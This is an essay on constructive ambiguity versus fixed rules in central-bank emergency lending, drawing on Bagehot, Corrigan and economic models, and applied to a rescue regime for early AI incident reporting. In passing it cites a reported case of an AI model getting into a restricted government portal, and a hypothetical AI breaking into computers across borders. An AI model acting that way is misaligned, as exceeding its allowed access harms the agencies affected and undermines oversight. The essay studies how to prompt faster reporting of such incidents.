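# Constructive Ambiguity versus Precommitted Rules for Emergency Rescue, and Which Suits Early AI Incident Reporting

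## The choice between a vague and a fixed promise of help

A rescue is emergency help for someone who could not cope alone, such as a loan to a bank, engineers for a flooded power station, or dollars for a government that has run out of them. The rescuer, meaning whoever decides on the help, must also decide how much to say beforehand. It can set a precommitted rule by publishing its terms and trying to bind itself to them. Or it can deliberately not say whether, when or on what terms it will act, which central bankers call constructive ambiguity.

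Central banks have long argued over this choice. In May 1866 the Bank of England let Overend, Gurney & Co., one of the largest money-market dealers in the world, fail, and then almost at once lent to nearly everyone else. In *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks* (2020), Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, traces the modern debate to that episode and writes that people have disagreed ever since about how explicit and how committed the terms of emergency lending should be.

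Governments that wanted early warning of dangerous AI incidents would face the same choice between fixing the terms of their help in advance and leaving them open until an incident happens. Suppose a company finds that one of its AI systems has broken into other computers and that the attack may be spreading abroad. Other states want to hear at once, and in return they may offer experts, a software fix, money, or help in getting the system shut down.

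In a milder case, an OpenAI model got into a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's health payments. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model reached individual patient or client records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that pieces the dates together from press and company accounts, reports that OpenAI noticed the activity in mid-August and told the agency on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by email to a public inbox. The agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had all taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*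 (2026).

OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account once its investigation was complete. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Because there was no standing offer of help to reporters, we can't learn from this case what an offer would have changed. About eight weeks passed before the company knew anything, and about four more before it disclosed what it knew. A promise of help would probably act mainly on those last four weeks, although it might also give operators (the developers, or the states responsible for them, that first learn of an incident) a reason to look harder for incidents.

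### What a promise of rescue does to caution

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to banks in a crisis when nobody else will. Banks need one because they owe cash on demand but hold loans they cannot call in quickly. Tucker, in *The lender of last resort and modern central banking*, describes the arrangement as two layers of insurance, in which banks insure households and firms against a sudden need for cash and the central bank insures the banks.

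People with insurance take more of the risk it covers, because someone else will bear part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. The relevant form here is reliance, the drop in precaution that comes from expecting to be rescued. A bank that relies on its central bank keeps less cash. An AI operator that relied on foreign help might test its systems less before release, or keep only a minimal incident team.

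The worry that rescues encourage risk-taking is as old as the theory of the lender of last resort. Henry Thornton, writing on British banking in 1802, thought that relief should not be "so prompt and liberal as to exempt those who misconduct their business" from the natural consequences. Goodhart (1999) quotes the passage in *Myths About the Lender of Last Resort* and explains that a rescue moves losses from the people who made the bad decisions to people who had no say in them, usually taxpayers, which makes the next decision riskier.

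This can happen only if the help spares the decision-maker some of the consequences, which it need not do. Goodhart repeats a story in which the head of a large American bank asks Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, how he would respond to a request for emergency funds. Volcker says he would be happy to discuss it with the man's successor. The story is false. Goodhart checked with Volcker, who wrote back that he wished it were true. If a rescuer saves a bank but sacks its managers, the managers have little reason to rely on a rescue. Similarly, a team could help contain a runaway AI system without sparing its developer an inquiry or a bill for damages.

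The principle that managers should lose their jobs when their firm fails tends not to be followed in practice. Some executives of Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, kept their jobs after the failure, as did the top management of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998. Goodhart explains that insiders hold information that is most valuable in a crisis. AI rescuers would probably face this difficulty to a greater degree, since the engineers who built a system are the people most likely to know how to stop it.

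Policymakers have long disagreed about how much weight moral hazard deserves. In September 2007, as credit markets seized up, the Bank of England's governor, Mervyn King, told Parliament that large emergency lending "encourages herd behaviour and increases the intensity of future crises". Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied in the *Financial Times* that the world had at least as much to fear from "moral hazard fundamentalism". Tucker, who was at the Bank at the time, recalls that its staff disagreed massively over the same question.

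### Short of cash, or bust

Much of the banking argument depends on the distinction between illiquid and insolvent banks. An illiquid bank owns more than it owes but cannot turn enough of its assets into cash today. An insolvent bank owes more than it owns. The example below adapts one that Tucker gives in a footnote to the earlier paper. In both columns, depositors ask to withdraw 20 this morning.

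| | Illiquid bank | Insolvent bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 5 | 5 |
| Safe loans, slow to sell | 85 | 85 |
| Risky loans | 10 | 0 (now worthless) |
| Total assets | 100 | 90 |
| Debts | 99 | 99 |
| Left for the owners | 1 | −9 |

The illiquid bank needs 15 more in cash than it has. If the central bank lends it 15, the bank pays its depositors, waits for its loans to come due and repays. Otherwise it has to sell loans in a hurry. If buyers will pay only 90 per cent of what the loans are worth, it must sell nearly 17 of them to raise 15. The loss of about 1.7 is more than the owners' entire stake, so a solvent bank becomes insolvent.

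Lending does not close the insolvent bank's shortfall of 9, but it shifts the whole loss onto the creditors who stay. In Tucker's example, the central bank lends 30 against 30 of safe loans, and the quickest creditors take that money and leave. The remaining creditors have 60 of assets to cover 69 of debts, so they recover about 87 per cent. Without the loan, all creditors would have recovered about 91 per cent. The central bank is repaid in full, so its accounts do not show the loss to the remaining creditors.

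It is hard to tell in time whether a bank is illiquid or insolvent. Goodhart calls it a myth that central banks can generally do so. A bank that could show it was sound would normally have found a private lender already, so almost any request carries a "whiff of suspicion". The exceptions are unusual cases, such as the Bank of New York in November 1985, whose solvency nobody doubted. A computer fault left it paying out for Treasury bonds but unable to accept the money coming in for bonds it sold, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to lend it an enormous sum overnight. In a later essay, *Balancing lender of last resort assistance with avoidance of moral hazard*, Goodhart (2017) adds that the definition of solvency is itself fuzzy.

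AI incidents pose a loosely similar problem. One operator may have a sound system and decent procedures but be overwhelmed for a week. Another may have a system that no outside help can make safe to run, so the only help worth giving is help switching it off. In the first hours after a report, a rescuer would have about as much trouble telling these operators apart as a central bank has telling illiquid banks from insolvent ones.

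### Four places for vagueness

The Working Party on Financial Stability in Emerging Market Economies (1997), a group of officials from rich and emerging economies chaired by Mario Draghi, advised authorities not to commit in advance to supporting a bank, and to keep discretion over "whether, when and under what conditions" they would do so. Gerald Corrigan of the New York Federal Reserve had made the best-known version of this argument to the US Senate in 1990. By contrast, the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot wanted the Bank of England to announce that in a panic it would lend freely, at a high rate, on good security.

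A promise of help has several parts, and a rescuer can be precise about one and vague about another, so the two positions are not strict opposites. The promise can be vague about whether help comes, who gets it, how much they get, and what the person who asks must give up in return. The wording and numbers in this table are invented to show how each part might look in a promise to AI operators.

| Part of the promise | Fixed wording | Vague wording |
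|---|---|---|
| Whether | Help follows every report that meets a stated trigger | States will consider helping |
| Who | Any state that reports, whatever its record | States that have acted responsibly |
| How much | Ten engineers for fourteen days | Appropriate support |
| Price | Free if the report comes within 72 hours and the team may read the system's logs | Conditions for agreement at the time |

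In practice, rescuers mix vague and fixed promises. The Draghi group wanted discretion over whether to help, but in the same passage it said that loans should in general go only to solvent banks with adequate collateral, and that shareholders should be the last to recover their money. *Transparency and Ambiguity in Central Bank Safety Net Operations* (Enoch, 1997) described bank safety nets in general as a mixture of openness and ambiguity, with the room for ambiguity already shrinking.

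A rescuer can be vague about whether it will help and still make a kind of commitment. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity*, the rescuer commits to helping with some probability, because a promise never to help is not credible and a promise always to help creates moral hazard. In practice, ambiguity more often means discretion, and *The IMF and the Lender-of-Last-Resort Function* warns that discretion risks inconsistency.

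AI rescuers would differ most from central banks in how much help they could promise. A central bank can create its own money, so in a domestic crisis it can credibly offer to lend without limit. Nobody can create experienced AI engineers at will, so any fixed promise from an AI rescuer would need a ceiling. In this respect, the rescuer would be closer to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends foreign currency to governments out of limited resources.

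The conditions attached to help go beyond money. For IMF borrowers, the main burden is making policy changes they would rather avoid. An AI operator might have to open its logs to engineers from a rival country, and if it can't find out beforehand whether it will have to, it has a good reason not to report an incident.

### Two tests

The analysis below uses two tests of a rescue policy. The caution test is whether the policy keeps people careful before trouble comes. The early-warning test is whether it gets them to report trouble soon after it starts.

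The tests can conflict. Goodhart observed in 1999 that IMF conditions had become so severe that nobody could see calling in the Fund as a soft option. Such severity encourages caution, but he thought the greater danger was that governments would put off asking until their reserves had gone and foreign capital was in full flight. Goodhart and Lastra make a similar point about banks in *Lender of Last Resort and Moral Hazard*. Strict penalties can make last-resort lending unworkable, so they would apply both the penalties and the publicity only after the support had been in place for a time. The underlying problem is stigma, the loss of trust that someone suffers when others see them asking for help. Tucker describes the design problem as finding a regime that firms will use before it is too late.

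Central bankers have worried a good deal about stigma, especially since 2007, but most of the argument over vague and fixed promises has been about how they affect banks' caution. One practical reason is that a bank short of cash tends to give itself away. It has to go to the market, where other banks notice, and its supervisor already has its figures. An AI incident may leave nothing that an outsider would recognise. Services Australia found out about one only because OpenAI wrote to it. Fischer and Presta (2026) say in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts. An AI warning regime therefore needs a policy that passes the early-warning test, or it will have no reports to act on.

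The choice between a vague and a fixed promise must also account for operators' caution, although it is unclear how much they would rely on being rescued. Much of the harm from an AI incident abroad falls on strangers whether or not help arrives, so the operator already has too little incentive to be careful. Foreign help weakens that incentive further only to the extent that it reduces the losses the operator would have borne itself, such as lawsuits, lost customers, or a forced shutdown. The operator's share of the loss may be small or large, depending heavily on domestic liability law.

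### What help could mean in an AI emergency

The help would include specialists who can read an AI agent's logs and work out what it did. It would also include the legal and physical power to shut systems down, for instance when copies are running on rented servers in several countries and the operator cannot reach them. Patches would close the holes a system had used to get in. Computing capacity could keep a hospital or payments service running while its usual AI system was offline. Money could pay for any of this or compensate the people affected.

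A leading developer probably knows its own model better than any rescuer does and would gain little from visiting experts, but it lacks authority over other people's machines. A small company, or a state whose ministries run on someone else's model, might need all of the help on offer. In banking, the bank that asks for a loan receives it, whereas in the Medicare case the developer had the information and the Australian agency had the vulnerability to fix. Anyone promising rescue in an AI incident would have to specify which of them the help was for.

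As of December 2026 no international body offers such help. A Just Security article about the sexualised deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok says that channels for a rapid, coordinated international response to AI harms "simply do not exist" unless the harm fits an older category, such as cybercrime. For cybercrime, the Budapest Convention runs a round-the-clock contact network, but only for its members and only for police work. Chatham House writes that the UN's digital technology office could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treats emergency protocols as still to be developed.

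Existing arrangements are mostly national. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes China, the European Union and the United States arriving at similar emergency mechanisms independently. There has been some movement between Washington and Beijing. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. In early October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was proposing a procedure for the two countries to notify each other if something went wrong with AI, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). Such a line would carry a warning, but it is still unclear what the caller could expect in return.

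## Bagehot's lending rule and what each part does

Henry Thornton, a London banker and member of Parliament, made most of the case for emergency lending in 1802, about seventy years before Walter Bagehot. In Thornton's England, small country banks issued their own notes. When people panicked, they swapped those notes for gold or Bank of England notes, which they hoarded, so less money changed hands, and prices and trade suffered. Thornton wanted the Bank to issue more of its own notes whenever this happened. Lacker (2024) argues in *Last-Resort Lending* that Thornton's aim was to maintain the money supply. Thornton explicitly denied that the Bank should try to relieve credit markets as such.

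The Bank was slow to accept this. In the panic of December 1825, it first protected its small reserve by lending as little as it could, until the country was, in the words of the minister William Huskisson, within a day of barter. It then lent against almost any sound asset, including bills of exchange, which are traders' written promises to pay in a few months. The panic subsided within a day or two.

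In 1844 Parliament tied the issue of banknotes to the Bank of England's gold and split the Bank into two departments, one to issue notes and one to take deposits and lend like any commercial bank. Many directors concluded that the lending side had no public duty in a panic. In 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government had to let the Bank exceed the limit on notes.

Overend, Gurney & Co. bought bills of exchange with short-term money from banks, and by the 1860s it had also put a lot of money into speculative ventures. On 9 May 1866, as depositors withdrew their money, it asked the Bank of England for £400,000. Three bankers, one of them a former governor of the Bank, examined the business and found it "rotten beyond redemption" (Schneider 2021, *The politics of last resort lending and the Overend & Gurney crisis*). The Bank refused, and the next afternoon Overend closed its doors, owing nearly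 £19 million. Over the following days the Bank lent £13 million of new money, more than twice the reserve it had held on the eve of the panic.

In September 1866 the governor of the Bank of England told shareholders that the Bank had refused help to nobody who offered proper security, and that it had a duty to support the banking community. *The Economist*, which Bagehot edited, took this to mean that the Bank would do the same next time. Several directors objected that a governor's speech could not bind the Bank. Seven years later, in *Lombard Street*, his book on the London money market, Bagehot complained that the public still could not tell how much the Bank would lend in a panic, or on what security. He wrote that lending a great deal without convincing people that you will go on lending was "the worst of all policies", and he asked for "a clear understanding between the Bank and the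 public".

### What each part guards against

Bagehot wanted the Bank to lend freely because a refusal spreads fear. If the Bank turns away one person with good security, he wrote, the news spreads through the market within half an hour, and everyone who was thinking of borrowing next week borrows today. He called a panic "a species of neuralgia", which "you must not starve". He also thought lending would protect the Bank itself, because other banks kept their own cash on deposit there and would not leave it there while the Bank let them fail.

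Bagehot's rule about sound borrowers is looser than most accounts of him suggest, because it tests the security they offer. The "sound" people are those "who have good security to offer", and the Bank can safely refuse the rest because they are "a feeble minority". This test is practical, since a lender can judge a bill of exchange much faster than it can audit the merchant who brings it. But good security protects the lender, not creditors who are slow to withdraw their money from an insolvent bank. Tucker, who thinks central banks should never lend to firms they know are insolvent, concedes that Bagehot does not state a solvency condition directly. Tucker considers the condition a fair paraphrase, and says that if it isn't, Bagehot was wrong. In 1866 the Bank seems to have used both tests, inspecting Overend's books and asking everyone else for security.

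Bagehot wanted the Bank to accept whatever counted as good security in ordinary times. Suppose a railway bond sells for £100 in April but only £70 in May, purely because nobody has cash. If the Bank lends against the May price, its terms reflect the panic price. If it lends against something nearer the April price, the holder can pay his debts without a forced sale. But if the fall proves permanent, the Bank may be left holding bonds worth less than the loan. In 1873, Bagehot complained mostly about uncertainty. Everyone knew the Bank would take good bills, but nobody could say with authority that it would take railway debentures, which he considered safer than India stock.

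Bagehot wanted the high rate to turn away people who would borrow only out of fright, leaving more of the reserve for those in real need. He called it "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity" and wanted the Bank to raise the rate early in the panic, so that the frightened paid early. A high rate would also draw gold back from abroad, and *Lombard Street* recommends "very large loans at very high rates" when a panic coincides with gold leaving the country. In these passages Bagehot does not present the rate as a punishment for the recklessness that got a bank into trouble, although people now tend to give it a broader purpose.

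Much of this reasoning depends on a limited stock of gold. It applies more to an AI rescuer with a handful of engineers than to a modern central bank. Such a rescuer would need some way to discourage operators who could manage alone from asking for help.

The last part is the announcement. Bagehot thought most people would stop scrambling for money if they were sure they could have it by waiting a day or two, so a promise they believed would reduce the amount the Bank had to lend. His second reason concerned the Bank's governors, who were City merchants serving two-year terms and very sensitive to newspaper criticism. A public code would give a nervous governor something to point to when critics attacked him.

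Later writers summarized Bagehot's advice as lending freely, at a high rate, on good collateral, to solvent borrowers. Anson, Bholat and colleagues (2017), in *The Bank of England as lender of last resort*, note that commentators, not Bagehot, worded the usual three-part version (freely, high rate, good collateral). "Penalty rate", meaning a rate above the market's, is also a later gloss on his "very high rate of interest". The formula usually omits the announcement, which matters most for the choice between fixed and vague promises.

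### Hankey's objection

Thomson Hankey, one of the Bank's most experienced directors, called the *Economist* article "the most mischievous doctrine ever broached in the monetary or banking world". He argued that a banker who knows the Bank will always find him cash will tie up his own. He thought the Bank should keep about a third of its deposits in cash, as any well-run bank would, and in a crisis bear its full share of the pressure but no more.

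Bagehot answered that the question was how the system worked, not how it ought to work. England's one store of spare cash was at the Bank of England, and someone had to lend in a panic. In the worst days of 1866 nobody could borrow even £50,000 of fresh money anywhere else, even against British government bonds. He also objected that no one could say beforehand how much a "share" of the pressure would be. He pointed out that the large London banks kept far less than a third of their deposits in cash. A third would have been £30 million, while all the private deposits at the Bank of England, including theirs, came to £18 million.

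That last point weakens both men's arguments. Banks were relying on the Bank of England, just as Hankey feared, but they were doing so while it refused to acknowledge any duty to help them. Its official silence had not led them to hold more cash. We can't tell from the figures whether an open promise would have made them hold even less, and Bagehot did not really address the question.

Bagehot took moral hazard seriously. Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, quotes him saying that if the system were starting afresh he would prefer each bank to keep its own reserve, and judges that he and Hankey disagreed less than their public dispute suggested. In a passage that Liberty Fund reprints as *Bagehot on Government, the banking system, and moral hazard*, he warned that aid to "a present bad bank" is the surest way of preventing "a future good bank". He was discussing where a government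 should deposit its own money, but the warning applies fairly easily to emergency lending. He thought it was too late to replace the Bank of England and suggested looking for ways to reduce the demands on it.

### Whether a high charge makes banks careful

The usual defence of a penalty rate today is that it discourages risk-taking. Borrowers will try not to need an expensive rescue, and the rate is public, whereas the chance of being refused a rescue is unknown. The rate also compensates the rescuer. But borrowers have to pay it when they are weakest.

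In this invented example, a bank has lost its depositors and must fund 100 of loans with emergency money for a year. It can make safe loans, which pay back 110 for certain, or take a gamble that pays 112 three times in four and nothing otherwise. If the gamble fails, the bank closes and its owners do not have to repay the debt.

| Emergency rate | Owners' profit from safe loans | Owners' average profit from the gamble |
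|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 8 | 7.5 |
| 8 per cent | 2 | 3 |

At the low rate the owners prefer the safe loans. At the high rate they prefer the gamble, even though it returns only 84 on average and the safe loans return 110, because a careful bank always pays the charge and a gambling bank pays it only if the gamble succeeds.

Repullo (2005), in *Liquidity, Risk Taking, and the Lender of Last Resort*, builds this kind of incentive into a fuller model. A bank chooses how much cash to hold and how risky its loans will be, knowing that depositors may withdraw at random. The lender of last resort decides whether to help based on what supervisors know about the bank's assets. The bank takes more risk when the lender charges a higher rate and less when it is required to hold more capital.

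Repullo also compares a lender that charges no penalty with no lender at all. The bank takes the same risk with its loans in both cases, but it holds less cash when the lender is there, which is close to Hankey's complaint about reliance. In the model, a penalty rate meant to curb reckless lending makes the lending riskier. The penalty would presumably also push banks to hold more cash, so a rescuer might still want it, but would have to weigh the larger reserves against the riskier loans.

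The result is theoretical, and its size depends on how likely a bank thinks it is to need the loan and on the form of the penalty. A charge that only surviving banks pay encourages gambling. Dismissal hurts the managers equally whether or not the bank recovers, though it gives them a strong reason not to ask for help. An AI operator facing a large bill for foreign assistance could be in a position like that of the bank in the table. It might gamble on an untested fix of its own, since it would be ruined anyway if the fix failed.

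### Whether sound banks still need a lender

Marvin Goodfriend and Robert King argued in 1988 that Bagehot's doctrine belonged to a time of undeveloped financial markets. They reasoned that banks now lend to each other constantly and know each other's business, so a solvent bank will find a private lender, and a central bank need only keep enough money in the market as a whole.

Rochet and Vives (2004), in *Coordination Failures and the Lender of Last Resort*, reply with a model of a run by professional fund managers who have lent to a bank. Each manager has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of what the bank's loans will pay and must decide whether to renew or withdraw. If withdrawals exceed the bank's cash, it must sell loans at a discount. A manager withdraws when the chance of failure looks too high, and that chance depends on what the other managers do.

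Invented numbers can illustrate their formula. Suppose the bank has 100 of loans and 10 of cash, and owes the managers 100, so it is solvent if the loans pay at least 90. In a hurried sale, buyers will pay only 100 for loans that would return 110. Each manager withdraws if the chance of failure seems greater than one in five. When the managers' estimates are very accurate, the bank fails whenever its loans will pay less than 97. A bank whose loans would pay 95, enough to repay everyone, therefore fails because each creditor fears that the others will withdraw.

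More cash would help, as Hankey would have said, but in this example the bank would need cash of 80 against its debts of 100 to rule out such failures entirely, which would leave it little to lend. Rochet and Vives therefore add a central bank that lends to any solvent bank. If it charges an emergency rate of 5 per cent, the point of failure falls from 97 to 93.5. The rate must be close to zero to bring it down to 90, the point at which only insolvent banks fail. A rate above 10 per cent would rescue nobody, because the bank would do better to sell its loans.

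They conclude that Bagehot was right that banks need a lender but wrong that it should charge a high interest rate. This holds only under some generous assumptions. In their model, the central bank can see what the loans will pay, and they admit that a real one, with less clear information, would sometimes lend to insolvent banks at the taxpayer's expense. They also leave out the bad habits that cheap loans might encourage. In a later part of the paper, where the threat of withdrawals keeps bank managers working hard, they want the lending to come with early intervention by supervisors and an orderly way of closing failed banks.

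Repullo objects to a high rate because it tempts the borrower to gamble, while Rochet and Vives object because it fails to save banks that deserve saving. The best remaining argument for a high rate is probably that it rations scarce help, though this argument has limits because stigma already keeps many borrowers away from cheap loans.

### How far the Bank ever bound itself

The Bank of England had mostly acted on Bagehot's rule before he wrote it down. Anson and colleagues went through its daily loan ledgers for the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866 and found that it lent more each time. In 1857 and 1866 it generally charged more than the market rate, while in 1847 it charged less and turned more applicants away. Losses stayed low and profits rose. The top fifth of borrowers typically got over three-quarters of the money. Flandreau and Ugolini (2009) likewise find that lending freely on good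 security developed gradually after 1847 and was normal by the time *Lombard Street* appeared.

Although the Bank had done this in three panics, Schneider finds no promise in the governors' letters and speeches to do it in a fourth. The governors lent willingly in May 1866 but avoided committing themselves in the following months, partly to protect the Bank's profits and its independence from Parliament. She describes this as constructive ambiguity and credits it with limiting moral hazard. It is hard to know how much it did so, because the crash had already sent around 200 companies into the bankruptcy courts and must have frightened the survivors.

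The Bank did once announce a firm rule in advance, but that rule limited its lending. After Overend asked for unlimited assistance in the panic of 1857, the Bank said in June 1858 that it would no longer lend to bill brokers such as Overend, except on certain fixed dates each quarter. In April 1860 Overend and its allies tried to break the rule by withdrawing £1.4 million in notes at once. The Bank held firm, and the notes came back within a fortnight. Everyone understood, though, that the Bank could set the rule aside in an emergency, and Schneider thinks this weakened the rule. The rule also did not make Overend careful. By early 1861 the outgoing governor was writing privately about the firm's heavy losses and "rather reckless business".

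Central bankers have claimed Bagehot's authority ever since. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis of 2007–09, said the Fed had responded as Bagehot would have wanted. Its lending rose from an average of under $250 million a day in the five years before August 2007 to a peak of over $400 billion in October 2008. Lacker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, rejects the comparison. Until October 2008 the Fed routinely sold government bonds to offset its loans, so the lending moved credit towards particular borrowers without increasing the money supply. Thornton and Bagehot wanted to increase the money supply, and both opposed lending aimed at chosen sectors or firms.

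This criticism assumes that emergency lending is meant to protect the money supply. It is less damaging if the purpose is to save individual sound banks, as Rochet and Vives think. Lacker's other criticism would apply either way. He argues that each intervention since has led more firms to expect help and made them less careful about managing their own risks.

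## How constructive ambiguity is meant to deter risk-taking

Gerald Corrigan, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought that banks would take fewer risks if they could not be sure of a rescue. On 2 May 1990 he told the Senate Banking Committee that the authorities should practise what he called "constructive ambiguity" about what they would do for a troubled bank, how they would do it and when. Diplomats already used the phrase for wording they leave vague so that both sides can sign. *Bank Insolvencies, Regulatory Forbearance and Ambiguity* (Vinogradov, 2006) credits Corrigan with popularising it among bank regulators.

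Corrigan gave two reasons for constructive ambiguity in a passage of his testimony reprinted by Wrightson, a firm that follows the Federal Reserve. He expected it to improve discipline, and granted that people in financial markets do not like uncertainty, "but that is just the point". He also doubted that anyone could write the rules down. He understood why some people wanted a "cookbook" for handling troubled institutions, but thought one "does not and never will exist".

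The cookbook argument would justify discretion even if uncertainty had no effect on banks. It is a weaker argument for silence, because a rescuer can publish what it knows about its own plans and admit that it can't foresee everything. The case for keeping banks guessing rests mostly on the claim that uncertainty disciplines them, which simple arithmetic can help test.

### Odds and charges

Suppose a bank's owners must choose between two projects. The safe one earns them 5. The risky one has a 50% chance of earning them 9 and a 50% chance of making the bank fail. If the rescuer saves the failed bank, the owners keep a stake worth 4, and if it doesn't, they get nothing.

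If a failed bank is rescued with probability z, the risky project is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × z × 4, or 4.5 + 2z, on average. The safe project is worth 5, so owners who care only about the average will choose it if z is at most 0.25, or one rescue for every four failures.

Now suppose the rescuer saves every failed bank and everyone knows it, but takes 3 of the owners' 4 as a charge. The risky project is worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 1, which is 5 again. The deterrent is the same because owners who gamble and fail keep 1 on average in either case. The rescuer can also mix the two methods.

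| Charge to rescued owners | Highest chance of rescue that still deters | Failures the rescuer lets happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 per cent | three in four |
| 1 | 33 per cent | two in three |
| 2 | 50 per cent | one in two |
| 3 | 100 per cent | none |

The two approaches differ when banks fail anyway, as some will through fraud, panic or bad luck. A rescuer that relies on ambiguity alone has to let three in four of these banks collapse. If each collapse costs depositors, borrowers and other banks a total of 20, the average damage per failing bank is 15. The rescuer that charges owners avoids this damage, although it has to pay for four times as many rescues.

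This charge also avoids Repullo's objection to a high emergency rate, because careful banks pay nothing. Under a high rate, they pay in full while gamblers pay only when they win. But the charge works only if the owners of a failed bank still have something the rescuer can take, and the rescuer will take it. If the owners would have nothing left, refusing to help some of them may be the only deterrent available.

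Corrigan's remark that people dislike uncertainty suggests a point in favour of ambiguity that the arithmetic so far omits. If the owners valued money by its square root, so that 9 was worth only three times as much to them as 1, they would avoid the gamble until the chance of rescue reached about 74 per cent. If rescue were certain, a charge of just under 2 would deter them equally. Ambiguity would then require the rescuer to let far fewer failures happen, though still about one in four. Managers with their careers at stake may well think like this, but shareholders who own pieces of fifty companies probably don't.

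In practice, the odds of rescue have been high. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal Bail-Out, Conditionality and Creative Ambiguity*, cites a survey by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker of 104 failing banks around the world. The authorities rescued 73 and liquidated 31. At those odds, the risky project above would be worth about 5.9, compared with 5 for the safe one, unless rescue also cost the owners about 2.6 of their 4.

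### Why a rescuer might choose at random

Central bankers practised ambiguity for years with little theory behind it. Freixas tried to supply some by comparing the costs and benefits of rescue. A rescue is costly because it repays lenders not covered by deposit insurance, which amounts to a subsidy for banks. Letting a bank fail is also costly, because the trouble may spread and a working business is lost.

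A rescuer that cannot commit to a policy will do whatever is cheaper once a bank is in trouble. Banks foresee this and arrange their borrowing to get the most out of the rescue they expect. A rescuer that can commit will consider how its policy affects what banks pay to borrow. Its best policy is to save some kinds of bank every time and choose at random among others. Only banks with little enough uninsured debt (borrowing that deposit insurance does not cover) qualify for the random draw. If ten banks fail and six qualify, the rescuer might save two of the six, and nobody could predict which two.

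Freixas finds that the condition can reverse. If uninsured lenders watch their banks closely and this keeps managers honest, the rescuer may do better to help only banks with enough uninsured debt. The exception is banks whose failure would harm society too much, which the rescuer should always save, a policy known as "too big to fail". Corrigan had recommended ambiguity especially for large institutions, but Freixas thinks it stops working for them.

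Freixas rejects the usual argument for keeping rescue policy secret, which is that banks would exploit the support and take more risk if the policy were announced. Banks that reason well can work out the policy from the rescuer's own interests, so announcing it would tell them little. He favours choosing which qualifying banks to rescue by lottery because saving all of them would cost too much, and that argument does not require the odds to be secret. He also finds that a rescuer able to commit itself always does better with the lottery than by letting every bank fail.

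Huang and Goodhart (1999), in *A Model of the Lender of Last Resort*, justify ambiguity without requiring the central bank to choose at random. If the central bank makes its choice only once, it should rescue only banks above a certain size. Over many periods, its best policy changes with the likelihood and effects of a failure and with the chance that the bank asking for help is insolvent. Outsiders who cannot see the central bank's estimates of these may think it acts arbitrarily when it helps one bank and later refuses a similar one. Huang and Goodhart also find that the best policy may not consistently favor larger banks, so banks can infer little from their size about whether they would be rescued.

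They also compare a central bank's two competing worries. When it worries mainly about moral hazard, it has little reason to rescue anyone and banks take little risk. When it worries mainly about contagion, the spread of failure from one bank to others, it rescues too readily and banks take a lot of risk. With both worries at once, its incentive to rescue is only slightly weaker than with contagion alone. This is a problem for Corrigan's argument, because if banks know that the central bank fears contagion, vagueness about its plans will not deter them much.

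Their model leaves out the incentives of bank managers, so we can learn little from it about how banks respond. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* (2012), by Sylvester Eijffinger and Rob Nijskens, focuses on those incentives. In this model, a bank decides how much capital (the owners' money) to use and how much cash to keep in reserve. Depositors then withdraw a random share of their money. If the cash runs out, the bank asks for help, which the rescuer can grant or refuse.

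In the example used for the diagrams, the bank's investment pays off 70 per cent of the time, and a failed bank costs society 10 for every 100 of assets. Refusing help costs 10 for certain. Granting it costs nothing if the investment pays off, but in the other 30 per cent of cases the rescuer loses its loan and society also bears the cost of the failure. The expected costs are equal when the average loan is about 23, which happens when capital and reserves together come to about 53. The rescuer would always help a bank that held more than that, because rescue would cost less than refusal, and would always refuse one that held less.

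In the model, neither certain rescue nor certain refusal can last. A bank sure of rescue would keep only the legal minimum of capital and reserves, while a bank sure of refusal would protect itself so well that refusing to rescue it would make no sense. The rescuer therefore chooses at random, and the bank holds a total of 53 in capital and reserves, far above the example's legal minimum of 5 each. No real bank holds nearly that much, so the example shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

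Eijffinger and Nijskens find that the chance of rescue rises with the penalty that rescued banks pay, as in the table above. With their numbers, a penalty above 18 per cent of the bank's size would make rescue certain. They rule this out by requiring the penalty to stay below what a failure costs society. So the case for deciding rescues at random depends partly on this limit.

The bank in their model can hold thinner reserves but can't choose riskier loans, so the result concerns reliance on rescue, not gambling. They also assume that the rescuer can commit to its odds of stepping in. That is a strong assumption, given that central bank responses to financial crises have become "close to systematic" since the Second World War, as Acharya, Rajan and Shu note.

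### When nobody knows the odds

The bankers in these models know the chance of rescue or can work it out. Corrigan instead wanted the authorities to leave people unsure. Economists call it risk when the odds are known, as with a die, and ambiguity when they are not. An experienced banker might estimate the odds from past rescues, but only if the policy and the economy have stayed much the same. AI operators would have less evidence, since no rescuer yet has a record of helping or refusing them.

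Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, examines what happens when bankers and depositors must guess whether a rescue will come. Both groups have the same information, but they may fear opposite outcomes because a rescue affects them differently.

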